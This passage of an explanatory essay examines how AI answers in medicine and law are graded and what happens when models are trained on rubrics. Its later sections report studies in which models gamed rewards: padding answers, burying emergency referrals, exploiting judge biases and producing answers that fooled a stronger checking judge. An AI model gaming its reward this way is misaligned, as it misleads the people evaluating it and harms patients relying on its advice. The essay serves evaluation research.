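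Benchmarks often use invented patients, so there is no real patient to grade the answers. Developers would have to ask people who have faced the same decision, since Mulley and colleagues doubt the value of preferences from people who only imagine being ill. They could ask each person to write down what mattered to her before she saw the answers, so that a warm style would be less likely to sway her. Some months later, they could ask whether she would still choose the same answer. Doing this for thousands of questions would be slow and expensive, but a sample of preference-sensitive cases could still show how often the rubric's author and the expert graders had made the patient's choice for her.

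## Correct conclusions reached through flawed reasoning

When the right advice doesn't depend on what the patient or client wants, there is often one correct conclusion. A grader who checks only whether the answer reaches it could pass an adviser who got there for bad reasons and fail a careful one who got it wrong.

The company head who wants to pay her engineer a bonus could get any of four replies. Suppose the final disclosure schedule lists the bonus, so she may pay it.

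| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right conclusion** | "You may pay it, because the schedule lists it." | "You may pay it, because a bonus is not a pay increase." |
| **Wrong conclusion** | "You may not pay it yet, because the schedule you sent me doesn't list it." (The client sent an old draft.) | "You may not pay it, because the agreement bars all bonuses." |

The lawyer with the old draft reasoned well from the facts she had, though a very careful lawyer would have asked whether the draft was final. The advice that a bonus is not a pay increase does no harm today, but if the client relies on it next month to pay her finance director a bonus that the schedule doesn't list, she may breach the agreement. A grader who checks only the conclusion would give this advice the same mark as the sound version.

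### A shortcut that nearly always works

Suppose ten men with angina ask what to take for chest pain. Nine can safely take nitroglycerin, but the tenth cannot, because he took sildenafil that morning. One doctor asks each man what else he takes. Another recommends nitroglycerin to everyone. They give the same recommendation to nine of the men, so a grader who checks only conclusions would score the first doctor at 100% and the second at 90%.

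A small test may miss the difference. If one man in ten takes sildenafil, about 35% of random samples of ten men will include no one who takes it (0.9¹⁰). A larger test would include some, but the doctor who never asks would still score about 90%, which looks good. The same doctor would be right only half the time at a clinic where half the patients take sildenafil.

If a model's score falls when the cases change, the model may have been relying on a shortcut. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that models did much better on exam-style questions than on decisions drawn from real hospital data. The hospital cases may have been harder, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models used shortcuts.

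Changing one fact at a time is a more direct test. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned clinical guidelines into small computer programs that take facts about a patient and return the recommended decision. They then changed one fact, ran the program again and kept the example only if the decision changed. They used the results to train a model, but such pairs would also make a good test, much like paired cases with opposite patient values. The doctor who never asks about sildenafil would fail every pair of patients who differed only in whether they had taken it.

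### Written reasons and the process behind them

A grader can read the reasons in an answer but can't see how the writer arrived at it. A doctor may recognize a rash at a glance and then write down textbook reasons. The Dreyfus brothers argued that experts fall back on beginners' rules when asked to explain themselves. If they are right, an excellent judgment can come with a poor explanation. A language model can likewise base its answer on one feature of the question and cite others in its explanation.

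A client who has to defend a decision needs a written argument that holds up, whatever process produced it, but a developer who wants to know whether the model will be right next time needs to know how the model reached its answer, and the written reasons are only indirect evidence of that.

In early research on medical images, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the model's written reasons as well as its answers, and found flawed reasons behind correct diagnoses (*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*). Other researchers tested the same model with and without the images. In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, it answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the images did not improve its accuracy. If the model had cited a shadow on a scan as the reason for one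 of its answers, it probably would have reached the same answer without the scan.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* cites similar work by Huppertz and colleagues, in which the model's accuracy was 8.3% with images alone and 29.1% when the prompt also gave context. The model often made up findings. It is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but removing an input is still a good way to test what an answer depends on.

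### Two models that were both right

Shen and colleagues tested whether doctors can see a difference between two correct answers. They took 30 cases in which both GPT-5 and their own much smaller model, MedGuideX, had made the correct diagnosis. Two practising physicians each compared the models' explanations for 20 cases, in random order and without knowing which model had written which. The published percentages leave out ties, but they fit only one set of counts for the 40 judgments on each quality:

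| Quality of the explanation | Preferred MedGuideX | Preferred GPT-5 | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The physicians saw differences that someone grading only the conclusions would have missed. But their preference for one explanation doesn't mean the other was unsound. MedGuideX's largest advantage was in completeness, which would tend to favor longer explanations. On validity, which is closest to soundness, the physicians preferred GPT-5 or saw no difference in 17 of the 40 judgments.

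On the full set of cases, MedGuideX got 41.4% of diagnoses right and GPT-5 got 55.0%. But MedGuideX's explanations covered 62.8% of the reasoning steps that clinicians had written for the cases, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5, according to a model grader. Someone who chose between the models by their explanations would therefore have picked the less accurate one. The measure also ignores false steps, so an explanation with every expected step and three invented test results would score 100%.

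Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, score the argument separately from the diagnosis. They adapt the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, which gives them five parts to score:

- the facts of the case
- the link from those facts to the diagnosis
- the medical principles behind that link
- the reasons against other diagnoses
- the stated degree of certainty

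Their results also show that the two scores can move in opposite directions. After one kind of training, a small model scored 32.1 out of 100 for its diagnoses and 60.8 for its arguments. After another kind, the same model scored 30.1 for its diagnoses and 70.8 for its arguments. Models graded all the answers, so the scores may partly reflect how well each answer followed the expected format.

The argument score averages the five parts. An answer with a worthless link between the facts and the diagnosis could still score 80 if the other four parts were perfect, even though the argument fails without that link.

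### A study that found little gap

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a wide gap between conclusions and reasoning. The researchers gave ten models the notes, laboratory results and scans of 300 patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists had agreed on a diagnosis for each patient and explained their reasoning. Three models then graded the ten models' answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including the diagnosis and the reasoning.

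The diagnosis and reasoning scores correlated at .85 and never differed by three or more points, so no answer had a perfect diagnosis score and a reasoning score of 1 or 2. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the models were not relying on superficial pattern-matching.

This conclusion depends on whether the graders could recognize bad reasoning behind a correct diagnosis. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the scoring. According to its methods section, the graders saw neither the patient's notes nor the specialists' reasoning. But its table of scoring rules defines the reasoning score as how closely the model's explanation matches the specialists' reasoning.

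If the graders had only the correct diagnosis for comparison, they could judge little more than whether the explanation sounded plausible, and explanations for correct diagnoses usually do. If they also had the specialists' reasoning, they could notice a missing step, but they might mark down a sound argument that differed from the specialists'. Either way, they did not have the notes, so they would often have been unable to tell that a model had invented a blood result. The same grader also gave both scores, so a good impression of the diagnosis could have raised the score for reasoning. The correlation is therefore only weak evidence that correct diagnoses rested on sound reasoning.

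One of the paper's examples suggests that people can also miss a gap in reasoning. A patient had collapsed with right-sided weakness and difficulty speaking. The specialists wrote that the brain scan showed no bleed, so a blocked artery was most likely. The model made the same diagnosis but wrote that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage", without saying what it showed. Ruling out a bleed matters because drugs that dissolve clots can make a bleed worse. The specialists, who had the full file, gave the model's reasoning 5 out of 5. The model may only have worded the sentence badly, and one example can't show how often people miss such gaps.

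In a better test, one specialist would judge which diagnoses are correct, and another would check the explanations for only those diagnoses against the file. Using different specialists would keep one verdict from influencing the other.

The study also tested, by accident, whether the diagnoses depended on the radiology reports. The researchers discovered that they had given the models images of the reports that were too small to read, so they repeated the work with legible ones. Six of the seven models they compared scored higher with the legible reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 2.90 to 3.28, while Claude 4.1 Opus stayed about the same. Most models' answers therefore depended on the reports, which readers could not have learned from the models' written explanations alone.

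### Authority as part of a legal answer

The right drug helps a patient even if the doctor chose it for the wrong reason. Reasons matter more in legal advice, because the client may have to use them to persuade a buyer, an opponent or a court. Suppose a lawyer correctly tells the head of a company being sold that she may pay a bonus, but cites a judgment about something else. The buyer's lawyer will point this out, and she will have no reply. A legal answer therefore needs the right authority (the statute or judgment that supports it) and an argument that connects that authority to the facts.

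*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, et al., 2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search legal documents before they answer, and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" citations. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still 17% to 33% of the time. The researchers' concerns included citations to real sources that didn't support the claim. The overall rate doesn't show how often a tool reached the right conclusion but cited the wrong source, and the tools have probably changed since 2024.

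The criterion "cites an authority for each point" would not catch such an error. A grader has to check that the source exists, says what the answer claims, and still applies to the client's situation. A program can check whether the source exists, but someone with legal knowledge usually has to decide whether it applies. Comparing the answer's wording with a reference answer cannot replace these checks. Nagl cites a study of case-law analyses in which the model with the closest match in wording also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

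*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) found that models on legal benchmarks sometimes answered correctly without identifying the governing authority, and sometimes named the right authority but answered wrongly. The paper recommends scoring the answer and its authority together. It acknowledges that its multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, because a model can find the right option by eliminating the others. The newest models might do better, and naming the right statute doesn't show that the rest of the argument is sound.

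Choosing the right option and arguing for it are different skills for people too. Nagl cites a study in which law students who used GPT-4 rose by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did no better on essays.

### Sound reasoning that a fixed key fails

A grader who insists on the expected reasons can make the opposite mistake and fail a sound answer because it differs from the model solution. German examination law guards against this by giving candidates *answer latitude*. Nagl explains that examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. A defensible solution with a thin argument can still earn fewer points than a stronger one. The rule resembles *Bolitho*, under which an accepted medical practice must also withstand logical scrutiny.

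Examiners also must not count the same error twice. A *follow-on error* is a step that is wrong only because of an earlier decision. Suppose a candidate gets the date of a contract wrong by a month, then correctly calculates a deadline from it. The deadline will be wrong, but the examiner must not penalize the calculation as a separate error. The examiner can still decide how much the consequences of the first error should count.

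Both rules matter in Nagl's example, where question A (was there a contract?) decides whether step B (did the client breach it?) arises. The rubric has to distinguish several situations:

| What the candidate does | Question A (4 points) | Step B (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Denies the contract for defensible reasons | Earns points for the argument | Does not arise, so neither earns nor loses points |
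| Does the same, but the task asks for an auxiliary opinion | Earns points for the argument | Still has to discuss the breach |
| Denies the contract wrongly | Loses points for the error | The examiner judges what follows against the candidate's own decision |
| Accepts the contract, then misstates the rule on breach | Earns points for the argument | Loses points for a new error |

An auxiliary opinion discusses the remaining questions in case the first conclusion is wrong.

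A fixed answer key that requires finding a contract could give zero out of ten to two candidates who find none, even though one reached a defensible conclusion without any mistake and the other made only one mistake. If the grader records why an expected step is missing, the two can get different marks.

The total is still a problem, because scoring the defensible answer out of ten is too harsh and scoring it out of four is too generous. For the separate path that Nagl recommends, the examiner could add a question that arises only if there was no contract, such as whether the client can get her deposit back. This question could be worth the missing six points if it is about as demanding as the question of breach.

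Nagl found no study that tested automatic graders of legal answers with alternative solutions or follow-on errors. The closest evidence comes from BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that he helped develop. Its model grader used a reference solution and ten general criteria, and its scores correlated .76 with the average of three human reviewers. Its scores differed most from theirs on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the reference solution.

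Sound medical answers can also be marked wrong under an answer key. Shen and colleagues used only American guidelines because recommendations can differ between countries, so a doctor who correctly followed another country's guidelines could be marked wrong under a key based on their work.

The answer key can also be wrong. Bassett and colleagues asked their most senior specialists to review the 20 cases in which the models and the original specialists disagreed most. When the senior specialists' diagnoses were used as the standard, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists. The senior specialists could see both sets of diagnoses, which may have influenced them, and 20 unusually disputed cases are weak evidence about the other 280. Still, some models had probably lost points for diagnoses better than the key's.

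The rule on follow-on errors suits exams better than real advice. Suppose a doctor misreads a child's weight as 20 kg instead of 12 kg, correctly calculates a dose at 15 mg per kilogram, and recommends 300 mg instead of 180 mg. An examiner testing skill may treat this as a single slip and reasonably give credit for the calculation. But the child still gets far too much, so the dose should fail a test of safety.

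The method in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* reduces the credit for a later step if an earlier one has failed. This makes more sense for a test of safety than for a German law exam, where it could amount to counting an error twice.

### Checking the steps or reading the whole

Criteria for individual steps work well when the rubric's author can name the step that matters. The lawyer who relied on the claim that a bonus is not a pay increase would fail "Checks whether the disclosure schedule lists the bonus." The doctor who recommends nitroglycerin to everyone would fail "Asks what other drugs he takes." But a grader using such criteria can confirm only that the step appears in the answer, not that the conclusion depends on it. The lawyer could mention the schedule in passing and still rely on the bad reason. Nagl also points out that a candidate may state a rule only to reject it,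 so a grader who looks for the rule could give credit for the wrong argument.

The wording of the criteria affects whether sound alternative answers fail. "Concludes that there was a contract" penalizes every candidate who denies it, while "weighs the reasons for and against a contract" gives credit for a good argument either way. Nagl would send an answer to the examiner if it takes a path the rubric doesn't cover. He also warns that a model grader must not simply choose the path that earns the most points when an answer contradicts itself.

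An expert who reads the whole answer can follow an argument that nobody foresaw and notice when a step doesn't support the next one. But she usually knows the expected conclusion, which may make her too generous to an answer that reaches it and too harsh on one that doesn't. An examiner could hide the answer's conclusion and ask her which conclusion the reasons support. If she can't tell, the reasons don't establish the conclusion. This test would still miss a false premise, such as "a bonus is not a pay increase", that supports the conclusion "you may pay it", so she would also have to check the premises against the contract.

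Nagl proposes testing graders with altered versions of one real answer. Removing a decisive reason should lower the score, and adding an invented authority should not raise it. A version that takes a different but defensible path should keep its credit. If an early decision changes and the later steps stay consistent with it, the score should change only as far as the examiner's rule on follow-on errors allows.

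Researchers could give the same versions to experts who grade holistically and compare how often each method makes either mistake. They should accept more than one mark for an answer when several are defensible. Nagl cites research in which model graders performed up to 31% worse when researchers had selected them by their agreement with a single forced label.

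## What happens when a model is trained on the rubric

Testing a grader on altered answers can show how it scores existing text. In training, the model also changes its answers to score higher, so a gap in the rubric that does little harm in a test can make the model's advice worse.

### How training widens a gap

Suppose a rubric for the aching jaw case gives 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 2 points for each of five minor remarks, and no points for the order in which they appear. A model writes four replies.

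| Reply | Ambulance advice | Minor remarks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | First | 3 | 0.80 |
| C | Last | 3 | 0.80 |
| D | Last | 5 | 1.00 |

A common training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each reply's score with the group's average, here 0.80. It makes replies like D more likely and replies like A less likely, and does not reinforce B or C. If the model's longer replies tend to put the ambulance last, training on this rubric will produce more replies that do, even though the rubric never rewards that order.

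A missing criterion for order might not matter in a test. If every model already opens with the urgent advice, the criterion wouldn't change their ranking. But training can remove that habit, because a model loses no points for dropping it. Medical students adapt in a similar way. Those who expected to be graded with a checklist asked more closed questions.

Training also favours whichever points are easiest to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that a correct decision about urgency may earn no more than a reminder to drink fluids. A small model can add the reminder almost every time, but it often gets the decision wrong. To see what a summed rubric would reward, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.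 Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Rewording alone moved the reward by about one point, so neither the deletion nor the needless test had much more effect than a change of wording.

### Adding up the points or giving one mark

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried two ways to turn criteria into a reward. They had GPT-4o write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, based on a reference answer. In the explicit version, a model grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

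**weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of all weights**

An "essential" criterion has a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7, an "optional" one 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. In the implicit version, the grader sees the whole list and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

The weighted sum can give a bad answer a high score. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.6. An answer that misses one essential criterion but meets everything else scores 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or 0.82, even though the instructions for writing the rubrics say that missing an essential criterion makes an answer invalid.

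Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each version. Both trained models beat the untrained one on HealthBench, but the one trained with the single mark did best overall, and the researchers warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing to compare several rewards, each a single mark.

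| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

These results suggest that a list of criteria helps a grader even if nobody adds up the points. They are weaker evidence against adding up the points, because the researchers set the weights by hand and other weights might have worked better. The grader who gave a single mark was also told to base it on the criteria, so it had little freedom to reward a merit that the list omitted. The test was also a rubric, which favours training with rubrics.

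Other variations fit Dawes's view that the choice of items matters more than their weights. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard for a model to write because it has to predict how answers will go wrong. This is harder during training because the answers keep changing.

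### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues followed a similar small model through training on medical questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward kept rising, but scores from a panel of three stronger models using the same rubrics improved much less. At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. The model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain.

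A stronger grader prevented most of this. The panel rejected only 15% to 21% of the new credits that grader gave, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score rose until the end of training. But *Checking the Checkers* reports that for 78.4% of the questions, other models comparing the answers without a rubric chose the one from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

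*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a larger reversal after Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics. The researchers evaluated the model with two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set was specific to each case, like the criteria used in training. The other set, which was kept out of training, contained criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

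| Qwen3-4B | Case-specific criteria | Physicians' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |

The trained model wrote answers about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in a long text.

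*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that the training grader's scores diverged from those of a stronger model during medical training. Its remedy is to leave out some criteria at random, using the same shortened list for every answer to a question, so that the model can't rely on any particular criterion being scored. This method can't add criteria that were missing from the original rubric.

These studies used models as judges, so they don't show that doctors would prefer the answers from before training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs, even though those answers were much shorter and model judges often favour long ones. But on science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so a model's overall preference is an unreliable standard on its own.

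The physicians' held-out criteria are better evidence, although a model applied those too. Defenders of rubrics can also cite them, since a list of criteria revealed the damage. A developer could add these criteria to the training rubric, but would then need new ones to check whether the model had learned to satisfy the added ones without improving its answers.

### What a length penalty can fix

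Length is the easiest of these side effects to measure. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, adjusts each answer's score for it. On a scale of 0 to 100, the rule is

**adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500**

An answer of 4,400 characters is 2,400 over the reference length, so it loses 1.47 × 4.8, or about 7 points. An answer of 2,000 characters loses nothing, and a shorter one gains a little. The adjustment can reverse a ranking. If one model scores 52 with answers of 4,400 characters and another scores 47 with answers of 2,000, the first falls to about 45 and ranks below the second.

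*InclusionMed* explains that the adjustment comes before averaging, and that only the final average is limited to the normal range. A single answer can therefore count as less than zero. The adjustment would take about 26 points from the reply about the baby's fever, so a score of 10 would become about −16. If each answer had a floor of zero, a model could make its worst answers even longer without losing more points.

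The length penalty is small compared with the points a criterion adds. In a 50-point rubric, meeting a five-point criterion raises the final score by 10 percentage points. A model could write another 3,400 characters to meet it before the penalty cancelled the gain. If developers used the adjusted score as a reward, training would discourage padding that earned no points, but the model could still raise its score with a long list of minor remarks.

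A larger length penalty would discourage the list, but it could also discourage an exception that a client needs to know about. No penalty of this kind can separate the two, because it depends only on the number of characters and not on the answer's content or order. It would barely discourage recommending a needless test, which takes only a few words, and it would reward deleting the key advice, because that makes the answer shorter.

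*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether length explained the damage. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% left its score on the physicians' held-out criteria about the same. At least for that model, length was therefore mostly a symptom of the damage rather than its cause.

### The same criteria, combined differently

Mahmoud and colleagues link the harm to faults that the rubric doesn't mention, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the verdicts on separate criteria. Its researchers tested this by keeping the wording of every criterion and changing only how they turned the verdicts into a reward. In one version, they grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it.

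This changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose three criteria are each worth a tenth of the total. The model meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one, the right decision about urgency, 20% of the time. The table shows how much the average reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, rises if the model meets one of these criteria ten percentage points more often, assuming the three verdicts are independent.

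| Improvement | Points added separately | All three required |
|---|---|---|
| An easy criterion, from 90% to 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The hard criterion, from 20% to 30% | 1.0 | 2.4 |

With separate points, both improvements earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model toward the harder one. Grouping the criteria makes improving the hard one earn 4.5 times as much reward as improving the easy one.

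Training with grouped criteria recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' held-out criteria, and having the grader give one mark for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. Adding up scores for separate criteria therefore caused part of the loss, but more than half remained under either method. Missing criteria are a plausible cause of the rest. The single-mark result may overstate the harm from adding up scores, because a grader who reads the whole answer can notice faults that aren't on the list.

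The researchers' method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a failure clause, such as a rule that an answer gets no credit for the group if it delays urgent care. After training with this method, the model scored 35.0 on the case-specific criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' held-out criteria. Both scores are higher than after training on summed points, but 36.8 is still far below the 54.1 the model scored before training. The researchers say the untrained model scored well on the physicians' criteria by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the case-specific criteria required.

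A failure clause resembles a gate within one part of the rubric. It also adds a requirement that may not have been on the original list, so ProRubric's results don't isolate the effect of combining criteria differently. A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another, because the method adds up the groups' points at the end.

### Training that improved both measures

Rubric scores and other measures of quality can improve together. The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate sample answers published with the medical rubrics, without a reward. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 35.1, and it also scored higher than the untrained model on the physicians' held-out criteria. But its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

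In writing tasks, training on the sum of rubric points raised benchmark scores, and both models used as judges chose the trained model's output in nearly every pair. This may be because extra material does less harm in a story than in advice about an emergency, or because the judges chose the outputs for their style. In medicine, ClinAlign's gains were also on benchmarks, not in doctors' preferences.

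Developers can also stop training before it does more harm. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. They have the model write an answer with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write that same answer with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In training with the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing or widened around the time the stronger panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

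This could keep a developer from trusting a weak grader for too long. But the panel used the same rubrics, so its agreement with the warning sign is no evidence about qualities that the rubrics omit. A model that had fully learned to bury the ambulance advice could still appear to have trained well.

### Rewards based on overall preference

Defenders of rubrics can reply that models exploit holistic rewards too. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to overfit to length, formatting and the habits of particular annotators. The lawyers in JudgmentBench favoured longer answers, so a model trained on their choices might learn to write longer answers even when the client didn't need them.

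Training could introduce flattery in the same way. If patients give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, training on those ratings will reward agreement even when the patient is wrong. The errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in warm chatbots are only indirect evidence of this, because those chatbots were trained on rewritten conversations, not ratings.

Using a model to give overall marks doesn't remove the danger. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers deliberately gave model judges eight biases. Models in training learned to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two. In another experiment, training against judges that reasoned step by step produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to check the results.

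The same review cites a checklist judge that was worse than specialized reward models at choosing the better of two existing answers, but produced better models when used for training. Measuring how often a grader agrees with experts on existing answers is therefore an incomplete test of its value as a reward. A grader with a few random errors may do less harm than a more accurate one with a single bias that a model can easily learn to exploit.

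With a rubric, a developer who notices that a model has started listing irrelevant diagnoses can at least look up which criteria reward them. Developers may also be able to automate some of this detection. In the experiment with the eight biases, the auditing model flagged all six runs in which training had exploited a bias, though it wasn't shown the judge.

To compare the methods directly, researchers would train three copies of the same model, one with summed criteria, one with a single mark based on those criteria, and one with a reward model built from doctors' choices. Other doctors would then compare each copy's answers with the original model's, without knowing which were which. The test would need some pairs of equal length, a separate check for factual errors, and cases in which the user holds a false belief. Without those controls, the doctors might favor answers for the length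 or flattery that the copies had learned in training.
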